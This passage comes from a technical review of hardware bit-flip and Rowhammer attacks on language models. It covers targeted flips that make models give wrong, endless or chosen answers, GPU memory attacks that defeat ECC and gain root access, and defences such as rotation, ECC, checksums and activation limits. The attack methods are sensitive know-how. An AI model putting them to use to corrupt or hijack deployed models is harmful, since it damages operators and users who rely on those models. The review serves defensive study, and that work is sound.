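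This is true even under SBFA's limit on size. Suppose a BF16 weight of 0.02 has an input of 300. Removing the weight changes the output by 6. Flipping one of its lower exponent bits multiplies it by 16, to 0.32, and changes the output by 90. If the largest weight in the layer is 1, the corrupted weight is still within the layer's normal range. In the down projections of Llama-3.1-8B, each input is multiplied by 4,096 weights, so one massive input can make thousands of small weights dangerous to corrupt, even if only one or a few are large enough to be dangerous to remove.

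The locations of these critical bits also overlap with those of the critical weights researchers have found in removal studies, more than they first seem to. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits were in the down projection of layer 1, which is typical of where those weights are found. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix from the search, they still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the down projection of layer 0. In Gemma-3-12B, the critical bits clustered in layers 11 to 17 instead.

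Part of the remaining difference may come from the search methods. The usual search for super weights looks only for activation spikes around down projections, whereas SBFA searches every type of parameter, so it can find normalisation weights, each of which rescales a whole channel for every token.

Far more weights become dangerous when nothing limits how large a flip can make them, as Rakin and colleagues found with an image classifier. In half-precision language models, the losses that Huang and colleagues measured after random flips are consistent with about 2.7% of flips reducing a model to guessing. If all the damage came from the one flip in 16 that hits the top exponent bit, about 43% of those flips ruined the model. That share is probably higher in BF16, where flipping the same bit enlarges a weight far more. Removing a single weight usually does almost no harm, even though almost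 any weight can do harm if it is enlarged enough.

### Wrong answers in readable text

SilentStriker, the attack by Xu and colleagues, tries to make a model give wrong answers in readable sentences, because gibberish is easy to notice. It searches for bit flips that make the important words of correct answers less likely without raising perplexity too much. The table shows the results of 50 flips in INT8 models. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers to GSM8K problems sounded, from 0 to 100.

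| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3 → 12.3 | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7 → 7.6 | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 → 8.7 | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2 → 0.0 | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7 → 9.1 | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero, but perplexity stayed far below the hundreds of thousands that Xu and colleagues measured after attacking the same models with GenBFA. The number of flips was fixed at 50, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy had already dropped sharply after 20 flips in the INT8 version and 40 in the FP4 version.

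The naturalness scores make the text seem better than it is. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to score as generously as possible, giving 60 to 80 points even to meaningless text if it contained recognisable words or phrases. All five damaged models scored in this range. One named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain in the world, which a reader might well believe. But when asked for the boiling point of water, the same model replied that it was hoping for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C", which is readable but would fool few people.

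Both parts of the search objective mattered. When Xu and colleagues dropped the penalty for high perplexity, accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero, but the naturalness score also fell, to 8.5. When they kept only that penalty, accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

### Answers that do not end

Other attacks aim to raise the cost of running a model. A language model keeps writing until it produces a special end token, and the operator pays for the computing used for each token. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bit flips that make the end token less likely. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights on 100 everyday instructions and cut off each answer at 2,048 tokens.

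| Model | Flips | Average length in tokens | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 260 → 2,048 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1 | 265 → 2,013 | 98% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2 | 250 → 2,033 | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2 | 215 → 1,874 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 | 384 → 2,034 | 99% |

The flips were all in the final matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Yan and colleagues changed only the end token's row, so the scores of all other tokens stayed the same. Softmax gives two tokens i and j probabilities in the ratio

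P(i) / P(j) = e^(score of i − score of j)

so their ratio does not change either. Suppose the end token has a probability of 50% and two other tokens have 30% and 20%. If a flip reduces the end token's probability to almost zero, the others rise to about 60% and 40%, and the first is still 1.5 times as likely as the second.

The damaged model therefore writes much as before until the point where the intact one would have stopped. After that, it has to continue a text that was already complete, so the formula does not guarantee that the rest makes sense. Some of the prolonged answers revealed the hidden instructions that developers give a model before a conversation.

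Flips elsewhere had less predictable effects. When Yan and colleagues flipped arbitrary bits throughout a model, the model often produced invalid numbers after only a few flips. Another attack they adapted, which could change any part of a model, lengthened the answers of Samantha-7B, a conversational model, to 1,749 tokens on average but cut Vicuna-7B's answers to three tokens.

### Wrong answers to chosen questions

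In *TFL* (February 2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, the team behind SBFA, tried to change a model's answers to particular questions without changing the rest of its behaviour. Their two questions asked for the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. They wanted the models to name a different president, such as John Adams or William Henry Harrison, and to give Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador as the highest mountain.

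All three models gave the chosen answers after a few flips in the final matrix.

| Model | Flips, INT8 | Flips, BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 14 |

The attack is easier when the model already ranks the wrong answer highly. At the point where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would write "George", that token scores 26.4 and "John" scores 17.4. The difference of 9 makes "George" about 8,100 times as likely, but "John" is still among the top three candidates. For Qwen3-8B, Guo and colleagues also tried the invented answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon". These took 32 flips instead of four and left GSM8K accuracy at 60% instead of 81%.

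The attack appears to harm factual knowledge more than Guo and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect on other questions as minor or almost absent. After the attack, the INT8 versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 36%, 48% and 52% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Xu and colleagues had measured 75%, 71% and 75% for the same models when intact. The two teams may have scored answers differently, since Qwen scored higher on a reading test after this attack than Xu and colleagues reported for the intact model, but differences of 23 to 39 points are too large to dismiss.

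The search also has to check for such side effects while it runs. When Guo and colleagues removed this check and let the search change any layer of the DeepSeek model, it used all 50 permitted flips without producing the chosen answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4%. The attack has succeeded on only two questions so far, so how well it would work on others is unclear.

### What the simulations assume

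All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. This is realistic for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but much less realistic for models that a company keeps private. However, the attacker does not always need to know the exact weights. Wang and colleagues chose bits in Llama-2-7B and flipped the bits at the same positions in three vision-language models built on it, without looking at the new models' weights, which further training had changed. Each of the 64 bits from the *AttentionBreaker* method cut accuracy on questions about images by at least half.

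The simulations also assume that the attacker can flip whichever bit the search selects. According to *DeepHammer* (2020), a chosen bit in real memory can flip only if the hardware has a weak memory cell at a matching position and that cell flips in the right direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Otherwise the attacker has to choose another bit.

The number of bits that could each ruin a model therefore matters. Suppose an attacker could flip only one in every 100 bits, scattered at random. If there were 52 such critical bits, the attacker would have a 41% chance of being able to flip at least one. If there were only two, the chance would be 2%. An attack that needed three particular bits would succeed one time in a million. An attacker who could influence where the weights sit in memory would have better odds.

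Attackers also need some way to reach the memory. *BitHydra* describes an attacker who is an ordinary customer sharing a server with the model, and *TFL* also places the attacker on the same machine as the model. Xu and colleagues consider phones and other small devices, which often lack error-correcting memory. Wang and colleagues study only the effect of a flip that has already happened.

Most of the tested models use all their weights for every token. *BitHydra* includes an exception, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the two flips it needed were in the final matrix, not in an expert. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* targets the routers of mixture-of-experts models to make them repeat themselves endlessly. Xu and colleagues did not test SilentStriker on any model of this kind, and point out that some systems move experts in and out of memory as needed. An attacker would have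 more trouble locating a chosen weight in such a system, and the damage would disappear when the system next loaded a clean copy.

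## Memory attacks and faults on real hardware

The simulated attacks assume that an attacker can reach a model's memory and flip chosen bits in it. Since 2025, several teams have tested this assumption on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. They have ruined image classifiers, copied a language model's weights and taken control of whole computers, but they do not report making a language model collapse.

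### How repeated reads flip a bit

DRAM, the common type of computer memory, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The Rowhammer attack exploits this by reading one row thousands of times between two refreshes, until a weak cell in a neighbouring row changes value. The attacker's program reads only its own data, but the neighbouring row may hold someone else's. Newer chips detect rows that a program reads too often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around this protection.

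Every GPU bit flip described here occurred in GDDR6, a widely used generation of GDDR memory. Gaming and workstation cards mostly use GDDR, while the GPUs in large data centres, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### One flip in an image classifier

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and found eight flips across four banks, which are independently operated blocks of memory. Those four banks hold only about half a gigabyte, so the whole card might have several hundred memory cells that can be flipped this way.

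They used the flips on five image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, that store their weights in half precision. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut each classifier's accuracy to below 1%. In one case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

None of the attacked models was a language model, but the same flip would probably harm one. Random-flip experiments on half-precision language models are consistent with about 43% of flips in the top exponent bit reducing a model to guessing. An attacker who only wants to break the model therefore doesn't need to find a super weight. It is harder to position the model's data in memory so that a weak cell holds a top exponent bit. Only one of the 16 bits in a half-precision weight is the top exponent bit, so eight weak cells at random positions have a 40% chance of including at least one that holds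 it.

For the attack to work, the attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card. The victim's weights also had to be in a memory row with a weak cell, and the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) had to be off. Lin and colleagues assumed the attacker had a user account without administrator rights.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC, which can correct a single flipped bit. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations and that nobody was exploiting the weakness. According to CISO2CISO, NVIDIA also recommended data-centre products for customers who need more assurance, and ECC is on by default in its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs.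 AMD's bulletin *GPUHammer*, published in December 2025, also pointed owners of its GDDR6 products to ECC.

ECC would have corrected all eight of GPUHammer's bit flips, because each was isolated. Many owners nevertheless leave ECC off because it slows the card somewhat and takes up some memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

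### From flipped weights to control of the machine

Researchers disclosed GPUBreach and two other attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, in April 2026. Hu, Brown and colleagues developed the attack in *GDDRHammer* partly because GPUHammer had covered only one card and a handful of flips. All three attacks targeted page tables rather than the victim's data. Page tables are the records that translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory.

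Page tables also keep programs apart, because a program can reach only the memory its own table lists. GPUs store these tables in the same memory as other data. If a bit flip makes an entry point to a page table, the attacker's program can rewrite its own table and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

An attacker who controls the page tables can write any value to any weight, so the location of weak cells matters far less. Such an attacker could set the super weight of Llama-7B to zero with a single write, though Lin and colleagues did not try this.

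They instead changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices, while it was in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights remained intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. They also stole a language model's weights by copying them out of GPU memory, which does not affect how the model runs.

The *GPUBreach* paper mentions an earlier use of Rowhammer on GPUs to jailbreak language models, which means making them comply with requests they would normally refuse. A jailbroken model must still write coherent text, so this earlier use is evidence that an attacker can alter a language model in GPU memory, but not that anyone has made one collapse.

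An attacker who controls the GPU can also gain control of the host computer. The usual barrier is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU to be off. GPUBreach worked even with it on (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026), and it gave an ordinary user full administrator (root) access.

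The April disclosures also showed that GPUs other than the A6000 are vulnerable. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested were vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory withstood the attacks. ECC still stopped all three attacks, because they produced too few flips for two to fall close together.

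### An attack that defeats error correction

That protection failed in August 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the chosen rows about 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had. With ECC off, they tested four banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank.

| Card | Flips found with GPUHammer's method | Flips found with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
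| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times as many flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on the A6000. When both methods ran on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 to 2,602 times as many flips. This increase shortened the time to take over an A6000 with ECC off from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

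More flips also make subtle attacks on weights more plausible. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the SBFA search found 52 bits that could each ruin the BF16 version, but only two in the INT8 weights. Suppose an attacker could move any 2 MB page of weights to any place on an A6000, and that half of the weak cells flip in the useful direction. At GPUHammer's density of 16 flips per gigabyte, the attacker would have about a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of the 52 critical bits with a weak cell. At GPUThor's density, a match would be almost certain with 52 critical bits and would have about a 28% chance with only two. These estimates are generous because no attacker can fully control where the weights go.

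The direction of the flips slightly favours the defender. The most damaging flip of a floating-point weight turns a 0 into a 1, but more than half of the flips appeared when the neighbouring row held only ones, so they turned a 1 into a 0.

ECC on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, and ECC then flips a fourth bit and reports a successful correction. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 places where two bits flipped within 16 bytes and two places where three did, both on the A5000.

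They then turned on ECC, but only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not offer the option. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. Each detected error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. With about one such error an hour and 18 minutes to restore the machine each time, the GPU would be out of service almost 23% of the time.

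They also gained root access with ECC on. The silent error allowed this even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, the detected errors also allowed it, because the GPU took about ten milliseconds to shut down. Preparing the attack without triggering the errors took about four days, and running it took under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the experiment supports this only for the A6000.

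GPUThor does not work on every card with GDDR6. It caused no bit flips on an A10, a data-centre card of the same generation and memory type as the A6000, or on a laptop version of the RTX 3080. It also failed on newer cards from the Ada generation, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X and on an A30 with HBM. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cards have different built-in protection or are not vulnerable. They did not attack any language models.

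| Attack | Cards with reported flips | Flips per GB on the A6000 | Result with ECC on | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | A6000 | 16 | stopped | weights of image classifiers |
| GeForge, April 2026 | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | stopped | page tables |
| GPUBreach, April 2026 | A6000 | 45 | stopped | page tables |
| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | A6000 | 758 | stopped | page tables |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | crashes and root access on the A6000 | page tables |

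NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarised it for its members. According to the summary, operators should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete remedy and that a driver update cannot fully fix a hardware weakness.

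### Language models in main memory

Two teams whose simulations the previous section described have come closest to attacking language models on real hardware. For their attack on chosen questions, Guo and colleagues profiled the memory modules of a test machine and found 5,490,033 bits that Rowhammer could flip, almost evenly split between flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Their method uses the locations of these bits to place pages of weights in vulnerable memory. If the machine had 16 GB of memory, about one bit in 25,000 would be flippable, a similar density to the A5000's.

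That density supports the idea that the bit flips used in the simulations can be produced in real memory. However, their attack targets the final matrix and needs between 3 and 14 specific flips, so the attacker has to find suitable memory locations for several bits at once.

Yan and colleagues describe a complete attack on a model stored in the GGUF format, from access to the host computer to a change in the model's output. The attacker needs remote access to the victim's machine and must run a program there. These are demanding requirements, and how realistic the attack is depends on the privileges that come with that access. Rowhammer would help an ordinary user who can run programs but not change the model, but it would not help an administrator, who could change the model directly.

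### Faults that nobody intended

Memory also fails without an attacker. The best-known field study of ordinary server memory, *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009), found that each year more than 8% of memory modules in Google's data centres had at least one correctable error, and about 1.3% of machines had an uncorrectable one.

Meta published comparable figures for GPUs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 72 of them to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory and six to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

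If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is one memory interruption per GPU every 34 years, or one every four years for a server with eight GPUs. Silent corruption occurred about once every 400 years per GPU, but this is an undercount, since Meta could count only the errors it noticed. In its 2023 report on the Gemini models, Google similarly expected silent corruption to affect large-scale training every week or two.

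Memory error rates also differ between hardware generations. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) found that the average time between memory errors on a research supercomputer was 3.2 times shorter for an H100 than for an A100. The 18-minute repair time in the GPUThor calculation comes from the same study.

GPUThor causes an uncorrectable error every hour on one card, hundreds of thousands of times more often than the interruptions Meta saw. The comparison is rough because Meta's GPUs used a different type of memory, but an operator who watches the error log could hardly mistake such an attack for random hardware faults.

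Silent corruption often starts in a processor's circuits, where memory ECC can't catch it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on healthy machines with models trained on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they gave wrong results. Most errors in individual calculations and gradients were small, but the models ended up with different weights, and some runs had sudden spikes in the training loss.

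The faults in that study were real, but the machines were selected because they were faulty, so the study measures how much harm a faulty machine does but not how often machines are faulty. The same limit applies more strongly to injection experiments. Huang and colleagues, for example, flipped random bits during inference. They inserted every error themselves, after the point where ECC would have corrected most real ones.

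If 2.7% of random flips in the weights of a half-precision model reduce it to guessing, as Huang and colleagues' results would allow, it would take about 37 uncorrected flips on average to ruin the model. This is a rough estimate, and it ignores real faults that affect many neighbouring bits at once. With ECC on, the memory corrects almost all single flips. Two flips close together usually stop the program, and the operator then loads a fresh copy of the weights. Accidental collapse is therefore most plausible on cards without ECC that keep a model loaded for months.

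### Who could disable a deployed model

An attacker who can edit the weight file doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can change any number in the file directly, including a super weight. Such attackers include insiders, intruders with administrator rights, and anyone who publishes a tampered copy of an open model for others to download. Rowhammer is useful only to someone who can run a program on the same machine as the model but doesn't have permission to change the model.

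Most people who use a language model cannot meet that requirement. A customer who sends text to a company's chatbot does not choose which memory rows the GPU reads or how often. In every GPU demonstration, the attacker ran code directly on the GPU.

Models are most exposed on GDDR6 workstation cards that several customers share, particularly with ECC off. GPUHammer used this setting, and it exists in practice because some cloud providers leave ECC off. A small open model would be a good target, since its weights are public. A card that only one person uses is also at risk if it runs untrusted code. The Next Web lists as examples a downloaded model, a software package in a training script, and an AI agent in a sandbox.

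The large models that companies run in data centres are much harder targets. They are spread over many GPUs, typically with high-bandwidth memory, on which GPUHammer and GPUThor found no flips. Their weights are also secret, although GPUBreach showed that an attacker with control of a GPU's memory could read them. The tests that found no flips covered few cards, however. Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 and its successors still rely on the same basic level of error correction, so a future attack that flipped three nearby bits could get past it.

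Even where Rowhammer works, corrupting a critical weight is rarely the easiest way to disable a model. With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 crashes for every silent error, and a crash takes the model offline no matter which bits were flipped. An attacker with root access can stop the program or delete the file. The main reason to corrupt a weight instead would be to hide the attack, because bad answers may look like the result of a software fault.

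## Tests of defences

Liu and Chen traced fatal bit flips to weights that multiply unusually large activations. Their defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads those activations over many channels. It changes the stored weights once, before deployment, and needs no retraining.

### Spreading large activations by rotation

A linear layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ has no effect, so

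XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The model stores QᵀW instead of W, and the program multiplies each input by Q as the model runs. The output stays the same, apart from rounding.

With two channels, one such matrix turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). The table shows the result for an input with one large channel.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (6, 0) | (4.24, 4.24) |
| Weights | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.283, −0.141) |
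| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change in output if a bit flip adds 1.28 to the first weight | 7.7 | 5.4 |

Mixing n channels divides the large value by √n. In OPT-125M, the method can mix the outlier with 511 other channels, which would reduce the error from 7.7 to about 0.34. To save time, the method mixes the most sensitive channels fully and the others less. Liu and Chen note that several spread-out channels can still add up in the same place, so mixing doesn't guarantee a smaller maximum for every input.

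The rotation defence was compared with three other methods. FaR reroutes important connections through other neurons. RADAR compares groups of weights with stored signatures and disables any group that doesn't match. QuaRot also rotates the weights, but its designers intended it to make compression easier, not to serve as a defence.

| Defence | Random trials that failed | Guided flips needed to push perplexity above 100 | Extra time to process a prompt | Extra time to generate a token |
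|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 3.4% | 2 to 18 | – | – |
| FaR | 0% | 46 or fewer | 149 to 759% | 51 to 221% |
| RADAR | 100% | 100 or fewer | 2.2 to 4.9% | −1.4 to 131% |
| QuaRot | 0% | 40 to more than 100 | 13.9 to 68.2% | 4.1 to 15.1% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0% | 79 to more than 100 | 5.2 to 14.1% | 0.5 to 9.8% |

The random test repeated the earlier 1,000 trials on each of four models with the defences in place. Three of the models had failed only once or twice without a defence, so zero failures with one is weak evidence that it works. The highest perplexities are stronger evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest was 8.43 with Rotated Robustness and 32,500 without it.

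The guided search covered all eight models. The attacker could see the rotated weights and calculate gradients from them. Six protected models survived 100 flips, while Qwen2.5-0.5B failed after 99 and OPT-125M after 79. QuaRot did equally well on the five largest models, so most of the benefit there comes from rotation in general. The newer method's advantage on SmolLM2-360M also depends on how widely it mixes the channels. With the setting used for the larger models, the model's perplexity reached 1,350 after 50 flips. Liu and Chen appear to have chosen the settings using the same kind of attack, which favours their method.

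Rotated Robustness increased the model's storage by 0.097% to 0.584%. The timings come from four models on an NVIDIA H200. Liu and Chen wrote their own GPU versions of FaR and RADAR, so better-optimised versions might be faster.

The defence covers only the INT8 weights of linear layers, not embeddings, quantisation scales, normalisation weights or the data that describes the rotation. Normalisation weights don't fit the method because each one rescales a single channel, and rotating the channels first would change the result. The tests also seem to have left out the final matrix. The 15.5 million flips per trial in Llama-2-7B imply about 6.48 billion eligible weights, which matches the attention and feed-forward matrices alone. *BitHydra* and *TFL* flip bits in the final matrix, so these tests don't show whether rotation would stop either attack.

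Rotation should also help against the removal of a single weight, although Liu and Chen did not test this. It can spread a super weight over thousands of stored numbers, so zeroing one of them would remove only a tiny part of the super weight's effect. However, rotation mixes only a matrix's inputs, not its outputs, so masking the critical output neurons that Qin and colleagues found in the down projection would do as much harm as before.

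### Error-correcting memory

ECC protects everything in a GPU's memory, including the parameters that rotation leaves out. Lin and colleagues report that on an A6000 it slows inference by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory (3 GB of 48 GB). It corrects single bit flips, but GPUThor later got past it by flipping several nearby bits.

Accidental faults can also affect several bits at once. In the high-bandwidth memory of data-centre GPUs, one faulty component can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits. Ko and colleagues simulated such faults in memory with the kind of protection that current chips use. The protection corrected only 0.003% of the faults but detected 99.996%. Such a fault therefore usually forces a restart instead of producing a wrong answer.

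Their alternative, RangeGuard, uses the same number of check bits to protect the approximate size of each number. It divides all possible values into ranges. If a number comes back from memory in the wrong range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the right one. In a version with four ranges, the lowest covers magnitudes below 2, and its typical value is 0.5. If a bit flip turns a weight of 0.02 into 7 × 10³⁶, the controller returns 0.5, which is still 25 times too large but would do little harm on most channels.

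In simulations, Llama-3.1-8B protected by RangeGuard kept nearly all its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, with one wrong bit in 10 million, while the unprotected model broke down at around one in 10 billion. ARC-Easy doesn't measure whether the protected model could still write well. RangeGuard needs no extra storage and slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008%, but it requires new hardware in the memory controller.

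### Checksums and clean copies

A checksum can catch mistakes that the processor makes during a calculation, which memory protection can't. The program sums each row of a weight matrix in advance. When it multiplies an input by these row sums, the result must equal the sum of the layer's outputs.

Multiplying the input (1, 2) by a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (0, 4) gives the outputs 3 and 9, which add up to 12. The row sums are 4 and 4, and 1 × 4 + 2 × 4 is also 12. If a bit flip turns the last weight into 20, the outputs add up to 44, and the mismatch reveals the fault.

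The row sums must be computed from uncorrupted weights. Huang and colleagues describe a version that sums the inputs instead and multiplies the result by the weights in memory. If a stored weight is already corrupt, this version misses the error because it appears on both sides of the comparison. The researchers applied the method only to matrices that shorten a vector or keep its length, which account for about 31% of the multiplication work. This recovered 80 to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults on four tests, two of which required written answers. They estimated the overhead by counting operations rather than timing it.

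Other designs try to avoid unnecessary work. *ReaLM* (2025) ignores errors too small or too rare to affect accuracy, but it needs a custom circuit. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tests a rule that needs less computation. A neuron's output can never exceed the length of its input vector times the length of its weight vector, so any larger value must be wrong. The rule misses errors that leave the output within this limit, and checksums remained the better choice for the routers of mixture-of-experts models.

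Huang and colleagues also had the model generate the first token of each answer twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82.2% of the harmful calculation faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%. The check would be much less useful against a corrupted weight, which would usually produce the same wrong token both times.

How a defence responds to a detected fault also matters. RADAR failed every random trial because the flips affected so many groups of weights that disabling them all ruined the model. Even an otherwise harmless flip could ruin the model if it landed in the same group as a super weight, because RADAR would disable the super weight too.

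Reloading a clean copy avoids this problem. An operator can regularly calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights in memory, compare it with the hash of the original file, and reload the model if the two hashes differ. Answers generated between the damage and the next check may still be wrong. The method also misses attacks that leave the weights intact, such as GPUBreach's.

### Protected copies of critical weights

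Llama-7B has only one super weight, and a protected 16-bit copy of it takes two bytes. If someone set the original to zero, a program would completely undo the damage by restoring the value before every pass.

Protecting a short list of bits is much less useful against bit-flip attacks. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested an ideal version of this defence, in which the defender knows which bits the attack ranks as most critical. Protecting the top 50, 75 or 100 bits lowered the attack's success rate slightly, but the rate stayed above 90% in every model.

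A list of super weights includes only weights that are dangerous to remove. A bit flip can make even a small weight dangerous if its input is large, and thousands of weights in a down projection share each large input.

In half precision, an ordinary input can be enough for a flipped weight to ruin the model. If about 43% of flips in the top exponent bit do so, as estimated earlier, a model with seven billion weights has about three billion dangerous ones. A list that long is impractical, so the operator might as well protect the whole model. Comparing two complete copies reveals any difference between them, and keeping three allows a majority vote, but these methods need two and three times the memory.

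### Limits on activations

A program can also reduce the damage by capping values that are too large. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) record the smallest and largest outputs of certain layers while a model generates its first token. They double these limits and apply them to every later token, replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest limit and any invalid number with zero.

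Earlier versions of this idea, designed for image models, set extreme values to zero. This is risky in language models, many of which collapse without their massive activations.

FT2 reduced wrong answers by 92.92% on average across seven models and three sets of questions. This test was more demanding than most because the models had to write their answers. In the worst case, OPT-2.7B with flips in exponent bits, wrong answers fell from 9.79% to 0.27%. FT2 slowed the models by 3.42% on average and by 8.91% at most.

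These results apply to a single random calculation error per answer. Sun, Zhu and colleagues assume that ECC protects the weights, and they argue that an error is unlikely to occur during the first token. But a corrupted weight would already be present when the program records its limits, so the limits could include corrupted values. Recording the limits in advance on a clean model would avoid this, but that took up to 217.5 hours on an A100. Massive activations also raise the limits. If a layer normally produces a value of 300 for one token, the limit is at least 600, so an error of several hundred on an ordinary token could pass.

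A number format with a smaller range can also limit the effect of errors. Huang and colleagues switched the down projections of Phi-3.5-mini from half precision to INT8. This raised accuracy on ARC from 81.76% to 83.01% when there was a fault, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when there was none. At those figures, the change improves average accuracy only if faults affect more than about 39% of the answers.

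### Training with faults

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of models, with between 8 million and 930 million parameters, on simulated faulty hardware. During training and use, the simulation randomly zeroed blocks of four weights in the attention and feed-forward calculations, choosing new blocks for each text.

McCourt and colleagues measured what share of a fault-trained model's capacity remained useful by comparing it with a model trained and run without faults. If a fault-trained model with 900 million parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 600 million, its useful capacity is two thirds. As models grew, this share first fell and then rose. The researchers take the rise as a sign that larger models learn efficient ways to correct errors. It is unknown whether the rise continues in much larger models, and they estimate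 that testing this would take about 10²⁶ operations.

In models with 50 million parameters, fault training preserved almost all capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training, while ordinary models lost capacity as soon as faults appeared. At high fault rates, ordinary models trained on more text could perform worse than those trained on less. But models trained with faults need more text to reach the same quality, and the amount grows with the fault rate.

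This kind of training should make a model less reliant on any single weight, because at a fault rate of 5%, for example, any given weight is missing 5% of the time. But McCourt and colleagues did not remove chosen weights, so the models might still have critical ones. The simulation also assumes hardware that detects its own errors and turns them into zeros, so the models were never exposed to an enlarged weight. Training that suppresses massive activations is another possible defence, but its effect on targeted damage is also untested.

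### Attackers who know the defence

Liu and Chen tested four defences against an attacker who knows exactly how they work. They took one fatal bit flip from each of three unprotected models and counted the bits an attacker would have to change to reproduce the damage in the protected versions.

| Model | No defence | FaR | RADAR | QuaRot | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2,714 | 1,906 |
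| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12,341 | 6,133 |
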